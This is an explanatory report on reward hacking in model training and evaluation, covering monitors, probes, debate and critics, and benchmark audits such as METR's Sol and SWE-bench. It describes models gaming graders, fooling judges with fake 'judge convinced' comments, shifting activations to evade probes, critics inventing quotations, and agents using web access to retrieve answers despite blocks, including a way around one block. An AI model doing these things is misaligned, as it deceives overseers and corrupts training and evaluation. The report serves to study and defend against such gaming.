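They then added a monitor that reads each attempt and flags suspected gaming. A monitor resembles a challenger, but it has no counterexample to prove its claim. One type was a judge, the language model Qwen3 235B. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while writing an answer). They trained the first probes on examples from other tasks.

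| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No monitor | All runs gamed |
| Penalty from the judge or a probe trained on other tasks | Most runs still gamed |
| Penalty from an artificial monitor with random errors, 70% or 90% accurate | As good as or better than the real monitors |
| Probe trained on this exploit, repeating the runs that supplied its examples | No runs gamed |
| The same probe in new runs | Less gaming, but activations shifted to evade the probe |
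| Dropping attempts flagged by a probe, without a penalty | No shift in activations, but some gaming continued |
| Easier problems, no monitor | 60% of runs gamed |

In a smaller, earlier version of the experiment, models trained without a countermeasure gamed about 79% of the evaluation problems. A penalty based on perfect knowledge of which attempts were gamed reduced this to almost zero without reducing programming ability, so penalties can work if the monitor is good enough.

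### How accurate a monitor has to be

The success of the artificial monitors is surprising because the real ones were at least as accurate before training. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing, and a flagged attempt lost 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, gaming earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when gaming started to spread. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of them, they earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points on average, more than gaming did.

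With a 70% accurate monitor, gaming would earn 1.4 points and honest work 0.65. More generally, if the penalty equals the reward for passing and the monitor's error rate is the same for gamed and honest attempts, honest work earns more only when the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the success rate of honest attempts. The monitor must be right more than 82.5% of the time if s is 35%, and more than 90% of the time if s is 20%.

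The rule helps explain why easier problems reduced gaming under monitoring. Easier problems also reduce gaming without a monitor, because an exploit's reward is less above average when many honest attempts pass too. The average starting success rate was 20% on the standard problems and 49% on the easiest set, where gaming began about 70 training steps later.

The artificial monitor made its mistakes at random, so the model could not learn from them as it could from the judge's mistakes, which had a pattern. Among gamed programs, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge. The share that printed labelled test cases, making the program look as if it was checking itself, rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were more common in programs that fooled the judge, though each was only weakly linked to the judge's accuracy.

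When the model was trained against the probe, gaming first spread through programs that the probe had scored wrongly from the start. Later the model's activations changed, so the probe scored the same text as less suspicious. An ordinary reward with a penalty was enough to produce this change.

Weak or rare penalties failed to stop gaming. But when the researchers doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's or judge's suspicion, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs. More capable judges did better. After training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had been about equally accurate before training. Developers should therefore test a judge in a trial training run as well as on a fixed set of examples.

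Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In medical chat, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An improved judge and an improved probe each reduced this by more than 20 percentage points. In a biography-writing task, where the model could gain by inventing facts, an improved judge stopped the gaming but a probe reduced it by only 9 points.

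Results from *hacktrace* (2026) are more favourable to probes. When Qwen3-14B trained without a penalty, 95.9% of its passing attempts were cheating. A penalty from a probe fitted to the model's own activations cut this to 4.0%. The probe that Wong and colleagues trained on the exploit itself also succeeded. Both probes required examples of the gaming they were meant to detect, so they are more like tests added after a successful hack than protection against a new one.

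### Blocking a shortcut during training

A developer who knows about a shortcut can also remove it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software repairs from GitHub, a site that hosts programming projects. A project's history may contain the official fix, so the developers removed the links and labels that led to later versions.

As training continued, the agent found new ways to get the answer. It reconnected the project to GitHub or downloaded another copy. The developers kept internet access because agents need it to install software and read documentation, but they blocked any command that contained both a link to a project and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

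The report says that a manual inspection found the gaming effectively eliminated, but it doesn't give a rate or the number of attempts inspected. With the block in place, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130 while benchmark scores improved, so the agent learned to do longer work. The rule may still be easy to evade, because a program that builds the link from two pieces and downloads from it with Python contains none of the banned combinations. Allowing connections only to an approved store of software packages would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on recognising every command.

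Other developers found the same leak. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model looking up future versions of a project during training, and *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that recovered answers from the project history, leftover build files and second copies of the source code. The Maco-RL developers deleted all of these and restored the protected test files before grading. Searching for stray copies of the answer takes little effort, and developers can do it before training starts, when the model has not yet learned anything from a leak.

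### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

Training a challenger could cause harm if it teaches the model to look for loopholes elsewhere. Wong and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues, who found that models went from simple to more complex gaming, and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that learning to game graders could make a model misaligned more broadly. They also point out that MacDiarmid and colleagues had to prime their model to game, such as through prompts or extra training. Priming may affect how well such results apply to models that discover an exploit by themselves.

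The risk depends on what the challenger does. Code-A1's tester earns reward for a valid input that exposes a real mistake, which is ordinary testing work. A model trained as the hacker in a hacker-fixer loop would earn reward for getting full marks without doing the task, which is the behaviour a developer wants to avoid. In the published loops, the researchers prompted the hacker but did not train it on its successes.

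One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. The developer tells the model to use the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards, hoping that the model has learned to game only on request. A challenger already works under such an instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method made gaming less likely to spread to other misbehaviour.

Inoculation is less dependable for stopping gaming itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), it almost eliminated gaming once the instruction was removed, but it also reduced honest performance early in training. Penalties preserved performance better. Removing examples of gaming from the data used before reinforcement learning also preserved performance better, and it kept gaming near zero throughout the run. In the earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B, inoculation worked well in some runs and almost completely failed in others.

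It is safer to train the challenger as a separate copy and never release it or use it as the starting point for another model. Code-A1 keeps its two models separate. ACE uses one underlying model but stores what each role learns in a separate add-on, which should also limit how much the challenger's training affects the other role. Neither study tested whether its challenger behaved worse on other tasks.

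Varied training creates a different risk, that a model will learn a general habit of working out what a grader rewards and producing that. If a developer keeps repairing graders and adding new environments, an exploit that works in only one place soon stops being useful. The general habit still works everywhere, as does solving tasks honestly, and variety alone doesn't determine which of the two a model learns.

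In the experiment with judges, the accuracy of the judge Qwen3 235B fell by 43% in the first three runs as Qwen3-4B learned to fool it. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30–34% on the same programs. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have prevented this. Until someone shows that they would, a developer who rotates several judges during training can't assume that one judge will catch a model that has learned to fool another.

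## Challenge rounds for tasks without a reference solution

Contest organisers settle challenges with a reference solution, but a research report, a product design or a large new codebase doesn't have one. If someone challenges such work, a person or a model has to decide whether the objection is sound, and this judge may have less expertise in the subject than either side.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for this situation. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The developer trains the agents on the verdicts, and a trained agent can then answer questions without a debate.

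In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has one fact to check and can ignore beaches, prices and weather. Unlike in refereed delegation, the agents choose which point to argue about.

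The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels. The agents could not fake a pixel, but a debater who quotes a document can invent the quotation if the judge doesn't look it up.

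Irving and colleagues also prove that perfect players could lead a judge with little computing time to the right answer on a very large class of problems called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes the players have unlimited computing power. Real agents have limits, and a dishonest agent can exploit those limits.

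### Arguments too complicated to refute

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that in debates between people, the side defending a wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument that the honest side could not refute briefly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes this as the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows that one of Alice's ten statements is false but not which one. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten again. After six rounds,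 the chance that he has picked the right range every time is one in a million. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she needs no special knowledge to win.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest agent can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the agents must write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

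Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid this by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge directly. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction and loses if she didn't.

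In the example, Bob can say that each of the ten statements is 90% likely to be true. Suppose for simplicity that the judge could check one range. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Her average gain is zero, so she can no longer profit from a flaw that neither side can find.

The guarantee for honest agents has two main conditions. Alice must know the answers to all the smaller claims she makes, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of those claims can't overturn the conclusion. To stay safe, the protocol rejects true conclusions that have only unstable arguments behind them. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step, so going from five claims to ten multiplies it by about 65,000. A July 2026 revision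 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The result is purely mathematical, and nobody has yet shown that language models trained this way would learn the strategies in the proof.

### Does an opponent help the judge?

Early experiments used questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Debates of one or two turns made no significant difference. Longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) helped, but the debaters could quote passages that the judge couldn't otherwise see. When later researchers let the judge read the text, the advantage of debate shrank. Much of the early benefit therefore came from showing the judge evidence that they lacked.

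Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. A developer who asks an agent to explain why its report is right is using a kind of consultancy. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), earlier work found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultants in these comparisons had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if consultants chose their own answers.

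*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both of these advantages. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed answer, and the solver always defended its own solution. The only difference between the two setups was whether a critic, the same model as the solver, also gave an opinion. The critic could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

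| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false-accept rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the false-reject rate hardly changed.

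Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it could summarise the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before using a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough if the result isn't used for training.

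People seem to benefit too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between two copies of Opus 4.5 on 10 little-known scientific and technological developments. The experiments had 507 human participants and were designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. With a lone consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Even 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements, where guessing gives 50%.

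AI judges had less room to improve and gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried a related method called prover-verifier games. They repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could assess, and used adversarial training to keep the verifier hard to fool. Elasky and colleagues point out that this method aims for reasoning that is easy to follow, which doesn't ensure a true conclusion.

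### Critics and the errors they invent

A critic can also help human reviewers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code. The training data came mainly from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. Like Truebit's planted errors, these bugs gave the researchers known errors to test a critic on. CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code for a median of about 50 minutes. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

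CriticGPT also invented problems much more often than the human reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false claims.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who rechecked the answer confirmed a serious one 24% of the time. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, about three quarters of the critic's objections did not lead to a much lower rating, and a project as short of reviewers as curl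 would struggle to check that many such objections.

### Training the solver and the critic together

A model in training can fool a fixed judge without a clever trick. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), AI judges graded school mathematics, and the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could make the judge harder to fool. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the official answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, Bob, who argued against the solver, Alice. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and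 Bob earned 0.25.

These rewards always add up to 1, so a model playing both roles can't raise its total by going easy on itself, as it could with Code-A1's rewards.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the official answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

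Steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who grades research reports without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

The critic, Bob, also learned to game the judge. In early trials, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice, the solver, of misreading the problem. Letting Alice write a rebuttal partly made up for the weaker judge. Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect, because Bob earned reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment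 by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic again learned to win with spurious objections.

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. Fixed tests did much better in Code-A1, perhaps because a reference solution corrected the tester's mistakes. On tasks with no reference solution, a developer may have to keep training the critic as long as the solver improves.

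### Models that make the same mistakes

A critic can't object to a mistake it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

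Suppose a solver gets 100 such questions wrong and a challenger also gets 50 of them wrong. At that rate, the challenger would agree with the solver on 30 of those 50 and raise no objection. If its errors were random, it would agree on about 17.

Models from the same company shared more errors with each other, and so did more accurate models. Choosing a grader from a different company therefore doesn't solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

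More recent studies find the same pattern in other areas. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. One correct dissenter would be enough in a programming contest, where the reference solution would prove it right, but here someone has to work out which dissenter to believe.

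*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specially for grading made many of the same errors as general language models, and that more expensive versions did too. Checking answers for contradictions can also fail, because models that share a consistent false belief don't contradict each other (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

Carro and colleagues found a related problem when AI judges discussed a case in groups. In groups of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed. Using different models may therefore help a group keep a correct objection, even if it doesn't ensure that someone raises one.

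A challenger that attacks the grader may benefit from resembling the agent, because it is likely to try the same shortcuts, and the developer can close them before the agent finds them. There is little evidence that this matters. Zhong and colleagues repaired KernelBench using Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker, and the repairs cut Claude Opus 4.7's success rate from 61% to zero. They worked as well against Opus as against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more closely related to Flash. Flash's access to the grader's code probably helped it more than any similarity to the later attackers. A developer could use a similar model to look for loopholes in the grader and different models, or people, to look for errors in the work.

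### Codebases that outgrow their tests

An agent that builds a whole software project from a written description can organise it in many ways that no fixed set of tests anticipates. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers grade such work. They gave the description and the finished project to a second agent, the evaluator, which turned the description into a checklist, examined the code and gave a score. The developers then compared the evaluator's scores with the results of the original projects' tests on 104 tasks, each with up to four versions built by different models.

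The evaluator often read the code without running it, and it gave good marks to projects that could not start. Sometimes it favored the author by repairing bugs before grading, running the author's own tests instead of writing new ones, or explaining why a failed test didn't matter. Unlike a Codeforces hacker, it had no reward for finding a fault.

With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best version on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. Adding more rules lowered this to 59.6%. Opus 4.7, with the better instructions, reached 70.4%. That is good enough for choosing between versions but less convincing for deciding whether a project passes. The projects that Opus rated as good enough averaged only 61.5% on the original tests, although some of those tests may have rejected valid designs.

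The evaluator's scores had a modest effect on training. A model trained on 9,139 projects the evaluator approved scored 23.5 on a separate benchmark, while one trained on the same number of randomly chosen projects scored 21.6. A model trained for longer on all 19,050 projects, without any evaluator, scored 24.8.

Where it could, the team graded websites on observations instead of opinions. A judge that looked at code and screenshots rewarded longer and longer code. Using a judge that watched a program click through the site in a browser avoided this and led to better websites. The team also treated users' replies as objections. In about 536,000 exchanges with a coding assistant, excluding the opening requests, 20% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on this feedback raised one internal benchmark score from 14.8% to 28.1%.

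On ordinary software repairs, where tests do exist, the team added a monitor that penalised suspicious ways of passing them. Passes that involved such behaviour fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts, while passes without it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the result, so undetected shortcuts would count as honest work. To reduce this risk, a reviewing agent regularly searched new attempts for unfamiliar shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed grader stays effective as a model improves.

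### An objection to a research report

Suppose an agent reviews 30 trials of a migraine drug and reports that most show a benefit, because 20 do. A challenger makes three objections.

| Objection | What the judge needs | Effect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent counted trial 7 as positive, but it found no benefit | The results page of trial 7 | 19 of 30, still a majority |
| The agent left out 12 trials that found no benefit | The 12 trials, and the rule for which trials to include | 20 of 42, no longer a majority |
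| The benefit is too small to matter to patients | A standard for how large a benefit must be | Depends on the standard |

The developer can first have a script reject any objection that doesn't identify a passage in the report and a source, or that includes a quotation missing from the source. Like a contest validator, the script can't determine whether an objection is right, but it would have caught Bob's invented quotations, and it takes none of the judge's time.

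The objection about trial 7 is easy to confirm but changes little. The challenger would have to overturn five of the 20 positive trials to remove the majority, so the conclusion is stable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense. If only 16 trials had been positive, one miscounted trial would have been enough to remove it. The reward should depend on how much the error changes the conclusion, just as a bug bounty depends on how serious the bug is.

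The missing trials matter more, and a reply from the agent helps narrow the dispute over them. The agent says that four of the 12 tested a different dose, which the inclusion rule excludes. That would leave eight missing trials and a result of 20 out of 38, still a majority. The challenger accepts two of the four exclusions but says the other two trials used the right dose. If the challenger is right about both, 10 trials were missing and the result is 20 out of 40, which is not a majority. If it is wrong about either, the agent's conclusion stands. The judge can therefore settle the dispute by looking up the dose in those two trials instead of reviewing all 42.

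This works only if the judge opens those two papers instead of choosing the more convincing speaker. It also fails if both models missed the same five trials, because neither will mention them and the judge will have no reason to look for them.

The third objection is different because the trials can't settle it. One reader may think one fewer migraine a month is worthwhile, and another may want at least three fewer. The models could argue about this for many rounds, and a judge would probably reward the better speaker. Whoever commissions the report therefore has to set the standard before the agent starts work.

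## Live evaluations: gamed scores and rejudging

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gamed a capability evaluation so often that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models do long tasks, could not give the model a reliable score. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. An exploit that runs alongside the hidden tests may reveal many of them at once, whereas a contest verdict reveals only a little about them.

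### One model, three time horizons

METR reports a model's capability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the task's length. The curve can be written as:

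chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 11.3 hours and b = 1, the curve predicts success in 85% of attempts at a two-hour task and 22% of attempts at a 40-hour task. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

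The curve depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It passes honestly twice, fails honestly once and passes by cheating three times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 2/6, or 33%. If it counts as success, the rate is 5/6, or 83%. If METR discards the cheating runs, the rate is 2/3, or 67%. If the model had cheated all six times, discarding those runs would leave no data for the task.

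METR calculated Sol's time horizon in all three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval's upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is so wide partly because METR already had few of the most informative long tasks, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR already considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

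Each rule makes an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed, which is too harsh if it took a shortcut on a task it could solve, while counting it as success assumes the model would have succeeded. Discarding the runs biases the estimate upward if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are the ones that went well. Thaman found that models gamed tasks more often when the honest work was harder, so the 71-hour estimate may well be too high. Even the 11.3-hour estimate isn't a safe lower bound, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success.

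The choice also changes how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. That figure puts it behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had estimated at 16 hours or more. At 71 or 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR called none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

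METR's later evaluations rely less on this one number. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, it relied mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun exercise and on information from Anthropic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a wider update on METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models, but METR still needs a rule for cheating on them.

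### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

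To look for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. All three could reproduce parts of the official fix or the problem description for some tasks, which means their training data included that material.

The two faults made each other worse. A test that requires a name the task description doesn't mention fails an honest programmer but passes a model that has memorized the official fix. One task required a parameter called edit_only that its description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web software involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

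A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved the other 418 would score 83.6%. The best reported score had reached 80.9%, so there was little room for honest improvement. The 83.6% ceiling is approximate, because some of the 82 tasks may be solvable but very difficult, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 tasks.

OpenAI published no corrected scores. Regrading old patches with new tests could have fixed the false rejects, but it could not have shown which patches a model had remembered. Yu and colleagues regraded patches from the same benchmark with stricter tests, and the leading agent's score fell by more than 16 points. Faulty tests had therefore lowered some scores by rejecting correct work and raised others by accepting wrong work, so no fixed adjustment could correct them.

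### How much of a score was looked up

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Agents soon found the answers to that benchmark too, because its tasks come from real bugs whose fixes were already public. Cursor, which makes coding tools and its own coding model, measured how often this happened. In June 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* described an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting.

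An auditing agent read the task and the full record of each run, without knowing whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix. Opus had found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's stored history in 9%. These were ordinary runs, unlike those in the BenchJack audit, where the agent was told to game the benchmarks.

Cursor then reran the models in a stricter setup. It replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

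| Model | SWE-bench Pro: standard | SWE-bench Pro: strict | Multilingual: standard | Multilingual: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | Less than 1 point higher than strict | Less than 1 point lower than standard | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored almost three points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard setup and more than four points lower in the strict one. Cursor's audit made its own model look worse, even though Cursor had an interest in how that model compared with others.

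If Cursor had only regraded the old runs and given zero for every retrieved fix, Opus 4.8's score on Pro would have fallen from 87% to about 32%. When Cursor reran the model without access to the answers, it scored 73%, so Opus could apparently solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up. A regrade measures how much of the score the model earned honestly in those runs, while a rerun measures what it can do when it can't look up the answers. METR's standard rule resembles the regrade, so it may also have understated Sol's ability.

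The strict score isn't a perfect measure of ability either. Blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer would normally use, and some leaks may remain. Jain found that the amount of gaming depended on the prompt, and that telling the model to keep working without stopping increased it. Cursor was also using old copies of the tasks, from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future fixes from the project histories.

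Other researchers found a similar drop. Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark made by researchers at three Chinese institutions. One of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 percentage points when the researchers closed the leaks.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, confirmed faults in 200 of them, and teams of five engineers found faults in 249. The agents and engineers disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. A developer who relied on agents alone to audit a grader would therefore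 have missed many of the false accepts. OpenAI again published no regraded scores.

Even a well-sealed benchmark protects only its own answers. No test suite guards against attacks on outside systems, such as those OpenAI models made during an evaluation in July 2026.

### Regrade, rerun or reuse

A contest organiser can rejudge a program exactly, because the contestant submitted only the program and it behaves the same whenever the organiser runs it. The new verdict is therefore the one the program would have received with the right tests. An agent's result also depends on what happened while it worked.

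Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark from the hardening experiments, now uses version numbers to show which old results remain valid. Terminal-Bench explained the system when it released version 4.0:

- A change to the first number means that everyone must run their agents again. This applies to new tasks, different instructions, and changes to the agent's tools, time or memory.
- A change to the second number means that old runs need only a new grade, for example after the maintainers loosen a test that was too strict or close a loophole.
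- A change to the third number means that old results still stand, because only documentation or other minor details have changed.

In the date-sorting task, if a test has the wrong expected order for two dates, the evaluator can correct the test and run it on the saved function. But if the instructions omitted the fact that some dates put the month first, the evaluator has to run the agent again with corrected instructions, because it might write a different function.

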